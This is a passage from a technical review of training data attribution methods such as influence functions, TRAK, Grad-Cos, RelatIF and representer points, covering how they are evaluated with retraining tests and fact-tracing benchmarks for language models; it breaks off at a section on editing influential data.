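| C, D | 0.2 | 4 | 0.40 | 4 |

With $d$ for the difference between the two ranks in a row and $m$ for the number of subsets, the LDS is

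$$1-\frac{6\sum d^2}{m(m^2-1)} = 1-\frac{6\times 2}{4\times 15} = 0.8.$$

The method overestimates the combined influence of A and B. This would happen if the two records were near-duplicates, because adding their scores would count the same evidence twice. A linear datamodeling score (LDS) of 0.8 means little with only four subsets, since one in six random orderings would score at least as high. Park and colleagues recommend using 100 to 500 trained models.

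Random variation between training runs also lowers the LDS, by an amount that depends on the task. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026) show in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* that when outputs are averaged over $R$ retrainings per subset, the measured LDS is the true correlation divided by $\sqrt{1+\lambda/R}$, where $\lambda$ is the variance between runs relative to the variance between subsets. They estimated a typical $\lambda$ of 3.43 for CIFAR-10 and 0.19 for QNLI. With five retrainings, a method that predicted the average outputs perfectly would score only about 0.77 on CIFAR-10 but 0.98 on QNLI. Estimating the variance between runs and correcting for it removes most of this bias, even with two retrainings per subset.

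### What a high LDS establishes

A high LDS is good evidence that the scores as a whole predict the effects of random changes to the training data. It is a weak test of the few highest-scoring examples, which are usually all that an explanation shows. Suppose 10,000 training examples each have an effect of plus or minus 1 and ten more each have an effect of 5. A method scores the 10,000 correctly but gives the ten a score of zero. On random halves of the data, the ten account for only 2.4% of the variance in the output, so the correlation is still about 0.99. Yet the method's top ten would include none of the ten most influential examples.

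A more direct test is to remove the top-scored examples and measure the drop in the output's probability. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) reports both this "top-k drop" and the LDS for passages in a prompt, where each removal takes a single run of the model. For training data, the test requires retraining for each query, because every query has its own top examples. The LDS is popular partly because the same set of retrained models can be used for all queries.

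Random removal also tends to leave redundant groups partly in place. Ilyas and Engstrom obtained their LDS of 0.96 by removing a random 1% of the data, which removes both copies of a given pair only about once in 10,000 times. A method could be wrong about every such pair and its LDS would barely change.

A low or missing LDS can be just as uninformative. *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution* (Heidari, Arefin and colleagues, 2026) considers four groups of training data in two pairs, where the model succeeds only if it trains on at least one group from each pair. By symmetry, each group has a Shapley value of one quarter, so the scores predict one half for every choice of two groups, but four of the six choices succeed and two fail. Although the Shapley values are exact, the LDS is undefined because the predictions never vary.

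Adding up any fixed list of scores assumes that each example contributes the same amount whatever else is in the data, which is false for the bank's two copies. In an experiment with eight groups of training data, Heidari and colleagues fitted a nonlinear datamodel whose direct predictions had a rank correlation of 0.74 with the results of retraining. When they instead added up one Shapley value per group, computed from the same datamodel, the correlation fell to 0.39.

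### Estimating the effect of a group

*Most Influential Subset Selection* (2024) shows that errors of this kind can lead to selecting the wrong group even in linear regression with exact leave-one-out effects. In one example, the two points with the largest individual effects are not the most influential pair, because two other points amplify each other's effects. In another, the two points with the largest effects partly cancel, so removing both has less effect than removing one. According to *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026), additive scores reduce the search for an influential group to picking the top-ranked points, which can count near-duplicates several times.

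Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, add a correction for pairs. Let $\delta_S$ be the sum of the influence function's estimated parameter changes for the examples in a group $S$. Their estimate of the effect of removing the group is

$$\nabla L(q,\theta)^\top \delta_S + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta_S^\top H_q\, \delta_S,$$

where $H_q$ is the Hessian of the query's loss. The first term is the usual sum of influence scores. The second contains a product for every pair of examples, which is positive when both push the model in directions that affect the loss similarly.

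On groups of similar examples, this method raised the rank correlation with actual retraining in all six settings tested, by up to 0.67. When it was used to choose 5% of a pool of about 270,000 examples for fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B, the resulting models averaged 66.9 over seven tasks, compared with 63.0 for a random choice and 57.3 for the examples with the highest ordinary influence scores. Choosing by these additive scores was worse than choosing at random, probably because the top examples were so alike.

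The correction is only partial, because $\delta_S$ is a sum of separate parameter changes. It would still miss the 4.81 cm effect of removing both small chairs, since the estimated change for each copy is tiny when the other copy remains and keeps the line nearly unchanged. Basu, You and Feizi proposed a second-order correction to the parameter change in 2020, but Heo and colleagues found it unstable on neural networks.

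The alternative is to replace additive scores with a datamodel that includes interactions. *ProxySPEX* (2025) describes one for CIFAR-10 that identified redundancy between very similar training images, as well as images of different classes that had more effect together than separately. Heidari and colleagues use tensor networks, which represent interactions among many groups with relatively few parameters. They first tested them on a reasoning task designed to contain strong interactions. It had 24 groups of training data, and three interchangeable groups taught each of two necessary facts. When fitted to 1,024 of the 16.8 million possible subsets, the linear datamodel had a squared error equal to 67% of the variance in the outcomes, compared with 7% for the best tensor network. The improvement was smaller when they fine-tuned Qwen2-7B on facts about sport and music, where a single tensor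 network explained 67% of the variance and a linear datamodel explained 58%.

These datamodels still need hundreds of retrained models, and most of the experiments used 24 groups or fewer. A bank with millions of records would have to group them first. Putting near-identical records in one group would solve the problem of the two copies, because the group has a leave-one-out effect of 1. This grouping would miss records that look different but affect the model in the same way.

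## Similarity between examples as an explanation

To group near-identical records, a bank needs a measure of how similar two records are. It can also use this measure to explain a decision, by showing the training examples most similar to the applicant and stating that the model treated the applicant as it treats them. This requires no retraining, so it is practical for large models, but people easily mistake the examples shown for the records that caused the decision.

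### Measures of similarity

Let $h(x)$ be the activations of the last hidden layer for input $x$. A common measure is the negative squared distance between the query's input $x_q$ and the training input $x_z$,

$$-\lVert h(x_q)-h(x_z)\rVert^2.$$

This ignores the training example's label. A copy of the applicant's file with the wrong label would get the highest possible score, 0.

Measures based on gradients do use the label. Write $g_q$ and $g_z$ for the gradients of the loss on the query and on the training example. The gradient dot product (Grad-Dot) and gradient cosine (Grad-Cos) are

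$$g_q^\top g_z \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{g_q^\top g_z}{\lVert g_q\rVert\,\lVert g_z\rVert}.$$

Replacing the Hessian in the influence score $\tfrac1n g_q^\top H^{-1} g_z$ with the identity matrix gives Grad-Dot divided by $n$, which ranks the examples exactly as Grad-Dot does. This replacement would not affect the ranking if the training loss curved equally in every direction, but in neural networks the curvature varies enormously. Grad-Dot does have its own causal meaning, because multiplying it by the step size estimates how much one more training step on $z$ would lower the query's loss, like a single term of TracIn's sum. However, this estimate is about the next step from the finished model, not the training that produced it.

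### Representer points

Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, write a prediction as a weighted sum over the training examples. Suppose the network's outputs, before their conversion to probabilities, are $W h(x)$, and training minimised the average loss plus a penalty $\lambda\lVert W\rVert^2$. Where the gradient with respect to $W$ is zero,

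$$W=\sum_i \alpha_i\, h(x_i)^\top, \qquad \alpha_i=-\frac{1}{2\lambda n}\,\frac{\partial L(z_i,\theta)}{\partial\, (W h(x_i))}.$$

Multiplying by $h(x_q)$ gives the prediction for the query:

$$W h(x_q)=\sum_i \alpha_i\, h(x_i)^\top h(x_q).$$

Each term is a similarity multiplied by a weight. Examples with positive terms for a class are "excitatory" and those with negative terms are "inhibitory". One network labelled an antelope as a deer. The most inhibitory training images showed antelopes together with other animals but had the other animal's label, which exposed a problem in the data.

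Because many networks were trained without this penalty, Yeh and colleagues refit the last layer with it to reproduce the original network's outputs. For an image network on CIFAR-10, this took less than a minute, and the new outputs correlated almost perfectly with the old ones. *DualView* (Yolcu, Wiegand and colleagues, 2024) instead refits the last layer as a support vector machine, so that only examples at the margin between classes get a score and the list of examples stays short. Both methods leave out how the earlier layers learned their representation. The survey *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) calls this a disadvantage compared with influence functions, which can use the whole model.

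Removing an example can also change the prediction by a different amount than its term in the sum. Suppose a model with a single weight is trained on two identical examples with feature 1 and target 1. With squared loss and $\lambda=0.1$, the prediction is 0.91, and each copy contributes 0.45. Removing one copy and retraining still gives 0.91.

### Why the same outliers keep appearing

A dot product is the cosine multiplied by the lengths of the two gradients, and the length of a training example's gradient depends heavily on how badly the model fits it. In logistic regression, the gradient is the input multiplied by the residual, which is the difference between the predicted probabilities and the label. With two classes, the residual is 49 times as long when the model gives the example's label a probability of 0.02 as when it gives 0.98. A mislabelled or unusual example can therefore rank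 first for any query whose gradient has even a small positive cosine with its own.

Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite (2020), in *RelatIF*, found this with influence functions too. When they explained a small CIFAR-10 network's predictions for 10,000 test images, only 2,279 different training images ranked first by influence. The network gave these images' labels an average probability of 0.43. Another of their models, which classified surnames by language, correctly labelled "Vasyukov" as Russian. The six most helpful training names for this prediction were all Russian, but the model misclassified them as Japanese.

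Their remedy, relative influence or RelatIF, limits how far reweighting an example may move the parameters, and asks which example changes the query's loss most within that limit. The movement is proportional to the length of $H^{-1}g_z$, so the score becomes

$$\frac{g_q^\top H^{-1} g_z}{\lVert H^{-1} g_z\rVert}.$$

For a given query, this method ranks examples by the cosine between the query's gradient and the parameter change each example causes. A variant divides each example's influence on the query by the square root of its influence on its own loss, which limits the change in the model's predictions rather than in its parameters.

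A model with two parameters can show the difference. Let the query's gradient be (1, 1). Example A, an outlier, has gradient (6, −2), and example B has gradient (2, 1). The training loss has curvature 1 along the first parameter and 4 along the second.

| Score (without the factor $1/n$) | A | B | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-Dot | 4 | 3 | A |
| Grad-Cos | 0.45 | 0.95 | B |
| Influence function | 5.5 | 2.25 | A |
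| RelatIF | 0.91 | 1.12 | B |

For a query with gradient (1, −1), perpendicular to the first query's, Grad-Dot again ranks A first, by 8 to 1.

With RelatIF, 8,264 different training images ranked first across the 10,000 CIFAR-10 queries, and their labels had an average probability of 0.92. The names selected for "Vasyukov" all ended in "kov". Barshan and colleagues also retrained a digit classifier without the top-ranked example for each of 100 test images. This raised the loss on the test image by an average of 0.0106 for influence functions, 0.0084 for RelatIF and 0.0048 for the nearest neighbour. The standard errors were about 0.0025, so the first two are hard to tell apart. Removing the example selected by influence functions moved the parameters about ten times as far as removing the one selected by RelatIF.

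Barshan and colleagues argue that showing the same odd example for many different queries undermines trust in the model. But if that example does affect all those predictions, a developer needs to know, and RelatIF hides this by dividing by the size of the example's effect. They accept that someone debugging a dataset may want both the influence function's list and RelatIF's. RelatIF is better understood as a separate measure than as a correction to the influence function.

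### Three tests for similarity measures

Hanawa and colleagues proposed three minimum requirements for such measures and applied them to six datasets of images, text and tables.

The model randomisation test compares the scores from a trained network and a randomly initialised one. If both networks give much the same ranking, the measure does not reflect what the model learned. The identical class test, already described, is meant to rule out explanations that justify "cat" with a picture of a dog. The identical subclass test randomly merges the original classes into two new ones, A and B, and trains the network on those. The top example must then share the query's original class, which rules out using a frog from A to justify classifying a cat as A.

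| Measure | Model randomisation | Same class | Same subclass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between raw inputs | failed | 62% | 64% |
| Distance in last hidden layer | passed | 88% | 63% |
| Cosine over all hidden layers | failed | 87% | 74% |
| Influence function | passed | 37% | 31% |
| RelatIF (the variant) | passed | 78% | 66% |
| Grad-Dot | passed | 70% | 40% |
| Grad-Cos | passed | 99.6% | 75% |

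Hanawa and colleagues concluded that only Grad-Cos met all three requirements, and they recommend it. However, only the randomisation test had a pass mark. The other two columns show average success rates, and 75% is a pass only by comparison with the alternatives. For a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10, Grad-Cos found the right subclass 43% of the time, compared with about 10% for random choice.

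Grad-Cos also has an advantage in the class test. For logistic regression, Hanawa and colleagues show that it equals the cosine between the two residuals multiplied by the cosine between the two inputs. With only two classes, the first factor is +1 if the labels match and −1 if they don't. When the inputs have no negative values, as with pixels, an example with the wrong label can never score higher than one with the right label. Distance in the hidden layer does not use the training labels, so its 88% is arguably the more impressive result.

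Passing the randomisation test is also weak evidence, since a measure that assigned random numbers to each model would pass. A useful score doesn't have to depend much on training, either. In *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints*, Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) computed scores on networks with random parameters. Influence functions, TracIn and TRAK still predicted the effects of retraining better than chance, though representer points did not. Some information about influence evidently comes from the data and the architecture.

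### An objection to the class test

Karthikeyan K and Søgaard consider these tests misleading. They draw a counterexample to a related check, which expects the best explanation for an exact copy of a training example to be that example. In it, removing a green triangle barely moves the boundary between two classes, while removing a green plus sign moves it a lot. The plus sign therefore has more influence on the triangle than the triangle itself does. They also argue against the class test on the grounds that examples from another class provide contrast, since a model learns to recognise cats partly from pictures without cats.

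Their argument holds even for a straight line. Suppose the bank fits the line to three past decisions, scoring a refusal as +1 and an approval as −1. It approved a customer with one missed payment and refused two others, who had missed three and four. The line gives an applicant with five missed payments a score of 2, and any score above zero means refusal.

| Customer removed | Applicant's new score |
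|---|---|
| Approved, 1 missed payment | 1 |
| Refused, 3 missed payments | 1.67 |
| Refused, 4 missed payments | 3 |

The approved customer supports the refusal most, because without that record the line is flat and missed payments have no effect. Removing the most similar customer makes the refusal stronger. A method that measured these effects perfectly would rank the approved customer first and so fail the identical class test. Koh and Liang report a real case of this, in which images of dogs helped a network recognise a fish.

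So the class test cannot rank methods for estimating influence, and the influence function's 37% is no evidence that it estimates the effect of removing examples badly. Hanawa and colleagues present the class and subclass tests as tests of whether an explanation convinces users, and they still work for that narrower purpose. If the bank tells an applicant "we refused you as we refused these similar people", the people shown should be people it refused. The subclass test is more informative because the labels don't reveal the subclasses, but it is a fair test of a measure only if the network distinguishes the subclasses. The randomisation test is still useful for rejecting measures that ignore the model, and it takes little compute.

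### What a similarity claim asserts

Two cases are similar if the trained model's activations or gradients for them are close under a stated measure, which anyone with access to the model can check. This similarity does not imply that either case caused the other's outcome. A network may represent two defaulters alike because of what it learned from thousands of other customers, and deleting either record could leave both the resemblance and the refusal unchanged. Consistent with this, Yadav and Chaudhuri found that removing nearest neighbours had little effect on predictions.

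*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) is unusually clear about the distinction between similarity and influence. It retrieves the training texts closest to an output, using the same encoder that feeds the model's predictions. It presents these texts under the heading "Similarity not causation" and does not claim that they influenced the model.

An explanation based on similarity also has to state its measure, because "similar" may not mean what a reader assumes. In *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026) rewrote questions from five benchmarks in seven answer formats, such as true or false, a choice of four letters, and structured data, and compared the gradients in eight language models. Gradients from different benchmarks with the same kind of answer had an average cosine of about 0.4, after correction for noise,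 while those from the same benchmark with different kinds of answer had a cosine of about 0. They also examined LESS, which selects fine-tuning data by gradient cosine. For a multiple-choice target, examples answered with a letter were 3.7 times as common in its selection as in the pool.

A high Grad-Cos between two fine-tuning examples may therefore mean only that both answers are a single letter. Such a match need not be an error, because training on examples in the right format often improves benchmark scores, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge. But it is a mistake to present the match as evidence that the model used related knowledge.

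Different measures also disagree. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared twelve of them on seven fine-tuned language models. Rankings based on gradients were almost uncorrelated with those based on text embeddings. Even Grad-Dot and the influence function had a negligible average rank correlation, yet a simple classifier could often use one method's results to predict which of two documents the other method would rank higher. The classifier fits a separate weight for each query and can reverse an order as easily as keep it, so the two methods probably agree on some queries and give opposite rankings on others. Schoenegger and Roth instead interpret the result as agreement on the relative importance of documents. The comparison included no retraining, so it can't show which measure best approximates the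 effect of removing a document from the training data.

### Prototypes and nearest neighbours

Some models use similarity to compute their predictions. A nearest-neighbour classifier stores the training examples and gives each input the most common label among the closest ones. A prototype model compares the input with a small set of typical cases, either selected from the data or learned. Researchers developed prototype models mainly for images, and *Prototype Language Models* (2026) is a recent example of work on text.

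Here the cases shown help determine the output. Suppose the bank's model takes a vote among the five most similar past customers, and three of them were refused. Deleting one of those three brings in the sixth most similar customer. If the bank approved that customer, the applicant's refusal becomes an approval, which can be checked without retraining. This holds only while the encoder that measures similarity stays fixed. If the bank also trained the encoder on the deleted record, retraining it could change which customers count as most similar.

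## Influence and relevance: tracing facts and grammar in language models

Given the prompt "Carleton College is located in the following country:", a language model answers "USA". Someone looking for the training documents that led to this answer probably expects documents about where the college is, but influence scores often rank other documents first. These other documents may have shaped the answer in a less obvious way, or the scores may be wrong.

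### Early tests on facts

In *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data*, Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2022) built the first benchmark for finding the training examples from which a model learned a fact. They fine-tuned the language model mT5 on about 1.6 million examples made from Wikipedia sentences, and used facts that it got wrong before this training and right afterwards. The ground truth for each fact was the set of training sentences that state it.

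They measured each method by its mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 divided by the rank of the first supporting sentence, averaged over the facts. If the first supporting sentences for three facts rank 1st, 2nd and 10th, the result is (1 + 0.5 + 0.1)/3, or about 0.53. BM25, a word-matching search formula that doesn't use the model, scored 0.78, compared with 0.62 for the best version of TracIn and 0.64 for the best comparison of activations.

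The test favoured BM25 in two ways. The queries and the supporting sentences used the same names, and mT5 had been pretrained on Wikipedia. It may have nearly learned some of the facts before fine-tuning, which would leave little to learn from the fine-tuning sentences and make their gradients small. Akyürek and colleagues call this saturation. They also tested invented facts about entities that each had several names, such as "entity-4" and "IV-entity". TracIn scored 1.00 on these facts and BM25 scored 0.88, but TracIn only had to rank a short list of candidates that included every supporting sentence.

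Chang and colleagues later trained a model with 8 billion parameters and scored all 365 million passages of its training data. Their method, TrackStar, compares the directions of two gradients after correcting them for curvature. Over 5,415 facts, its mean reciprocal rank was 0.34, compared with 0.69 for BM25. They then trained the model for one more step on a single passage and measured how much the fact's probability rose. The average rise was 2.11% for TrackStar's top ten passages and 0.83% for BM25's.

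In a similar comparison using only Wikipedia sentences, those known to state the fact raised its probability by 0.52%, while TrackStar's choices raised it by 0.90%. This suggests that influential text and relevant text are different things, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. The extra step is a gradient step from the finished model, so the test suits a method that compares gradients at that point. The test also can't measure what a passage contributed during pretraining.

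Park and colleagues tested the methods more directly, by removing the texts that each one ranked highest in the 2022 benchmark and fine-tuning mT5 again. Removing TRAK's choices cut accuracy by 34%, compared with 10% for BM25's choices and 12% for the texts that state the facts. They concluded that the benchmark was at fault, because its ground truth was a poor guide to what the model's answers depended on. One likely reason is that mT5 could still use information from pretraining.

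In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) used EK-FAC to rank 5 million pretraining documents by their influence on how two Cohere models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, answered factual and simple mathematical questions. The answer to a factual question appeared in the top 500 documents 55% of the time for the smaller model and 30% for the larger, which was asked more obscure questions. For mathematical questions, the figures were 7.4% and zero. The top documents for these questions often demonstrated a method instead. For all 20 questions about the slope of a line, the larger model's top 100 documents included code or formulae for calculating slopes.

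Ruis and colleagues infer that the models learned procedures rather than looking up answers. They acknowledge that the documents that mattered may be so rare that a sample of 5 million missed them. They consider this unlikely, partly because the sample did contain answers to steps in 13 of 20 arithmetic problems, and those documents ranked low by score.

If a user only wants to check a claim, a text search may be enough. *OLMoTrace* (2025) describes a public tool that searches trillions of tokens of training data for passages that match a model's output word for word. A match shows that the model trained on that wording, but the model might have written the same thing without it.

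BM25 isn't always the best method. In *DATE-LM*, Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) reworded texts so that shared words were less of a clue, and found that no method was best across all their tasks. According to Yu and colleagues, BM25 did worse than gradient-based methods on this benchmark. The benchmarks differ in their training data, queries and tasks, so comparing them can't show why the methods rank differently.

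### Removing a property and looking for it

A model may not have learned a fact from the sentences that state it. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues therefore checked what the model had learned from particular text before they tested any scores. They chose a property, such as containing a reflexive pronoun like "himself", and found every training sentence that had it. They trained one model on the full corpus and another without those sentences, and kept only the queries that the full model got right and the reduced model got wrong. For each of these queries, they scored about 5 million sentences and counted how many of the ten highest-ranked had the property.

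For grammar, each query was a pair of sentences, such as "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself". Sindlinger and colleagues ranked training sentences by their influence on the correct sentence minus their influence on the incorrect one, so that what the two sentences share mostly cancels out. For reflexives, and for words like "anymore" that need a negation, ranking by influence on the correct sentence alone worked poorly. This limits the method in practice because someone asking about an ordinary output rarely has a matching incorrect sentence to use for the subtraction.

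The models resembled GPT-2, and the largest trained on 5.6 billion tokens of Common Corpus, a collection of freely usable text. A separate model trained on Wikipedia. The table's last column shows the share of the top ten sentences that had the property, for the best of three methods.

| Property | Accuracy, full data | Accuracy, sentences removed | Top ten with the property |
|---|---|---|---|
| "There are few cars" | 98.1% | 91.3% | 86% |
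| "I'm not playing anymore" | 86.0% | 54.0% | up to 51% |
| "Which girls ran?" | 58.7% | 44.5% | up to 51% |
| "The boy hurt himself" | 75.0% | 49.9% | 30% |
| Facts, Common Corpus | 18.8% | 15.1% | 35% |
| Facts, Wikipedia | 20.5% | 17.3% | 26% |

K-FAC, which omits EK-FAC's correction of the curvature along each direction, did best on grammar. TrackStar did best on facts, and a plain gradient cosine was the weakest. The 86% covers only the few queries that the reduced model failed. That model still got 91.3% right, perhaps because the filter missed some sentences or the pattern is easy to infer from others.

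All of BM25's top ten sentences contained a reflexive. The influence methods therefore had plenty of suitable sentences to find, but 70% of the sentences in their top ten had no reflexive. Many of these were still related to the query. "The boy hurt his knee", for example, could help a model learn that "boy" goes with masculine pronouns. Sindlinger and colleagues found such partial cues in most of the remaining top sentences for grammar. However, they chose the categories of cue after looking at the sentences, and did not retrain the model without those sentences. Pronouns and negations are also common, so a high-ranked sentence could contain one by chance.

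### Why facts were harder

The factual queries came from a benchmark of 7,731 facts, each linking two entities, such as Warsaw and Poland. Only 601 of these pairs appeared together at least ten times in the Common Corpus text, and 3,221 in Wikipedia. For each fact the full model knew, Sindlinger and colleagues removed every sentence that named both entities. If one entity was fairly rare, they also removed the sentences that named it alone. Accuracy fell by only 3.7 points on Common Corpus and 3.2 on Wikipedia.

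These net figures understate how much changed. The full Common Corpus model got about 113 of the 601 facts right. The reduced model lost 52 of those, nearly half, but must have gained about 30 others. Some of the gains have a simple cause. For example, without sentences about Warsaw, the model was less likely to favor Warsaw over Prague as the capital of the Czech Republic.

Random variation between training runs probably accounts for some changes too. Sindlinger and colleagues trained each model only once, with the data in a different order for each. A fact counted as known only if the model got it right in three different phrasings, so a small difference between the models could easily change the result. If the reduced model lost a fact by chance rather than because of the removed sentences, even a perfect attribution method would not necessarily rank those sentences first. Training the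 full model a second time with a new data order would show how often this happens.

With K-FAC on Wikipedia, 66% of the top ten sentences named only one of the two entities, and 19% named both. The first figure is less surprising given that sentences naming one entity are far more common. The scoring rule was also strict, since it counted a sentence with only one entity as a miss even if the filter had removed it as possible evidence. Short fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." made up 22% of the top sentences, which looks more like a fault in the method. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute this to their scaling of all gradients to the same length, which gives a single name more weight in a very short text.

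### Planting invented facts

Yu and colleagues took the opposite approach and added facts that the model could not have known. Their benchmark, CATT, uses a language model with 4 billion parameters, fine-tuned on documents about invented functions. One function, for example, returns the same new symbol for every number. Another language model wrote the documents in seven styles, including tutorials and cheat sheets, without using the wording of the test questions. A second task taught invented rules for sorting objects into two queues. Because the facts were invented, the model could learn each one only from the documents about it.

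If a fact has 50 supporting documents, recall is the share of them that a method ranks in its top 50. On the function task, with 50 facts and one document per fact, TRAK's recall was about 0.9 and EK-FAC's was 0.70. With 50 documents per fact, TRAK's recall fell below 0.1 and EK-FAC's fell to 0.45. The other gradient-based methods stayed below 0.35 throughout. BM25 did well on both tasks because each function's name, or each rule's particular words, identified the right documents.

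Yu and colleagues also added distractors, one-line documents that copy the wording of a test question but describe a different function. The distractors reduced TRAK's recall to almost zero and lowered EK-FAC's.

Most users would want a method to find the source of a fact, and a low recall shows that it failed to do so. The method may still have estimated leave-one-out effects accurately, because with 50 redundant documents for each fact, even exact leave-one-out effects might not rank the right documents first.

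The distractors also may not be irrelevant. Each one ends in the same answer symbol as the fact it accompanies, so training on it could make that answer more likely after that wording. A method that gives a distractor a high score could be right about its influence and wrong only about where the fact came from. Retraining without the distractors, while keeping the real documents, would show whether the distractors have this influence.

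### How confidence lowers the score

Yu and colleagues traced much of the failure to the loss function. Let $p$ be the probability that the model gives to the correct next token. The usual loss, $-\log p$, is called cross-entropy. The negative log-odds, $-\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, instead compares the correct token with all the alternatives. The derivatives of the two losses with respect to $p$ are $-\frac{1}{p}$ and $-\frac{1}{p(1-p)}$, so their gradients point in the same direction but differ in length:

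$$\nabla L_{\text{cross-entropy}} = (1-p)\,\nabla L_{\text{log-odds}}.$$

When the model is almost certain of a token, $1-p$ is close to zero and the cross-entropy gradient nearly vanishes. Suppose a training document contains the answer, which the model now predicts with a probability of 0.99, and an incidental word that it predicts with a probability of 0.20. If their scores with log-odds gradients are 10 and 0.5, cross-entropy multiplies the first by 0.01 and the second by 0.80, which gives 0.1 and 0.4. The incidental word then counts four times as much as the answer. Akyürek and colleagues described this form of saturation, in which a fact leaves a weaker trace in the gradient as the model learns it better.

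Averaging over the whole document weakens the evidence further. If one token out of 100 scores 10 and the rest average zero, the document scores only 0.1, which noise can easily exceed. Yu and colleagues therefore averaged only the ten highest-scoring tokens. The table gives the recall of the gradient dot product with distractors and 50 documents per fact.

| Loss used for the gradients | All tokens | Ten highest tokens |
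|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.01 | 0.30 |
| Log-odds | 0.35 | 1.00 |

The two changes together raised average recall by 35 to 72 percentage points across six methods. In one document about a sorting rule, cross-entropy scored the names of objects highest, while the log-odds gradients scored the words for the outcome highest, and the document rose from 1,499th to 12th out of 1,500.

Dropping the factor $1-p$ is hard to justify from the influence formula, which requires the gradient of the training loss. But the formula can be badly wrong about examples that the model fits well, as it was about the small chair. A score that ignores how well the model fits an example may avoid some of this error.

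Retraining supports the change. Yu and colleagues repeated the removal test on the 2022 benchmark and compared the drops in accuracy for the largest number of documents removed. With log-odds gradients, the drop for TRAK grew from 8% to 40%. With both changes, the drop grew from 30% to 46% for EK-FAC and from 7% to 23% for the gradient dot product. Selecting the top ten tokens changed the drop by only six points at most, in either direction, and it adds a setting that a user has to choose without knowing the right answer. Standard TRAK's drop of 8% is far below the 34% that Park and colleagues reported, which suggests that results on this benchmark depend heavily on implementation details.

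### Indirect evidence for grammar

Language models can learn a grammatical pattern even when developers remove every direct example of it from the training data, so other sentences must help. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (Dai, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses influence scores to look for those sentences. One of its 15 patterns requires a model to prefer "Most adults who left Victoria noticed themselves" to the same sentence ending in "herself", even though "Victoria" is closer to the verb than "adults".

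For each pattern, they scored 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences with EK-FAC, normalised as in RelatIF. They used hand-written rules to set aside the direct examples, then removed the 60,000 highest-scoring remaining sentences, about 2.5% of the data, and retrained with the same initialisation and data order. They repeated this for five initialisations and compared the results with removing other groups of sentences. The 270 retraining runs took about 5,700 GPU-hours, even though each model had only 67 million parameters.

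Removing the influential sentences always reduced accuracy more than removing random sentences of the same length and similar word frequency. Averaged over the five initialisations, the additional loss ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points, with a median of about 12. Removing a pattern's own indirect evidence lowered accuracy on that pattern by a median of 11.4 points, compared with 0.3 for removing another pattern's evidence, so the influential sentences were not simply useful for everything.

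Removing the sentences that BM25 selected did less harm than removing the indirect evidence, so shared vocabulary cannot explain the effect. For the five patterns with at least 60,000 direct examples, removing 60,000 of those examples also did less harm. Sentences that contain the exact pattern can therefore matter less than sentences that don't.

Sentences described as "indirect" can still be related to the pattern. One of the influential sentences for the pattern above was "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves." It has a plural subject and a matching reflexive, and lacks only the intervening clause that makes the test sentence difficult. For the 11 patterns where Dai and colleagues could measure this, the influential sentences met the structural conditions in the rules at a median of 4.7 times the rate of random sentences.

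Dai and colleagues did not check the sentences by hand for direct examples that their rules had missed, so some may remain. The largest losses were mostly in patterns that the models had barely learned, which may depend on a few fragile cues. The experiment also tests groups of 60,000 sentences, and a group can have a large effect even if many of its sentences have none. The result therefore doesn't confirm the score of any individual sentence, including the ESPN one.

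### When an influential document looks irrelevant

Chang and colleagues give several examples of high-ranking passages that do not state the fact. Their model correctly answered that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, but the top passage was about a professor in California with the same first name. For a question about the native language of the Dutch poet Carel Steven Adama van Scheltema, the top passage gave his birthplace as Amsterdam. For "Cadillac was formed in the city of Detroit", the top passage was an advertisement for a podcast about games and comics.

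The passage about Amsterdam is the easiest to defend, since a birthplace is good evidence of a native language. Akyürek and colleagues similarly note that a model could infer that Barack Obama was born in Hawaii from a sentence that gives his birthplace as Honolulu, but their benchmark would count that sentence as a mistake. The passage about the professor could also have helped, if the model guessed the city from an Ethiopian first name. In Chang and colleagues' results, 62% of the top passages contained at least part of the answer, and these passages may have made the model more likely to give that answer to any question of the same kind.

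The podcast is harder to explain. Chang and colleagues regard it as noise, and suggest that long or repetitive passages can build up a high score from many slight similarities. They are probably right, but a reader's failure to see a connection is weak evidence that none exists, and a plausible story, like the one about the professor, is also weak evidence that a passage mattered. Dai and colleagues therefore suggest testing attribution methods on grammar, where linguistic theory provides an independent way to tell which sentences should be related.

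A benchmark that checks for stated facts would count all three passages as errors. It is useful for comparing search tools, but it can't show whether a method scored the passages badly or the model learned the fact indirectly. Following the design of Sindlinger and colleagues, one could remove every sentence that names both Cadillac and Detroit, then retrain several times to see whether the answer depends on those sentences. If it does, a method that ranks none of them highly has missed a real cause. But the answer could also depend on the podcast page, which this experiment would leave in the data.

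Planting invented facts in the training data gives the clearest test of whether a method can find a fact's source, because the source is known. Even then, the model's answer may also depend on other documents, such as those from which it learned the form of the question. Testing the influence of the podcast page would require removing it and retraining the model, with random removals for comparison. Removing one page out of 365 million would almost certainly have no measurable effect, so a realistic test would remove thousands of high-scoring passages that don't state the fact. If the answer changed after this removal but not after random ones, at least some of these apparently irrelevant passages would have been a real influence. If the answer stayed the same, the passages might still matter, because others could have taken their place.

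## Whether changing influential examples changes behaviour

Many people want to use influence scores to fix models as well as explain them. Jinesis AI Lab and EuroSafeAI, which use influence functions in safety research, argue that tracing a harmful output to particular training documents would let developers correct the data, which would be more robust than patching the model with further training. This approach would work only if editing high-scoring examples changed the model more than editing other examples.

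### Local predictions and practical leverage

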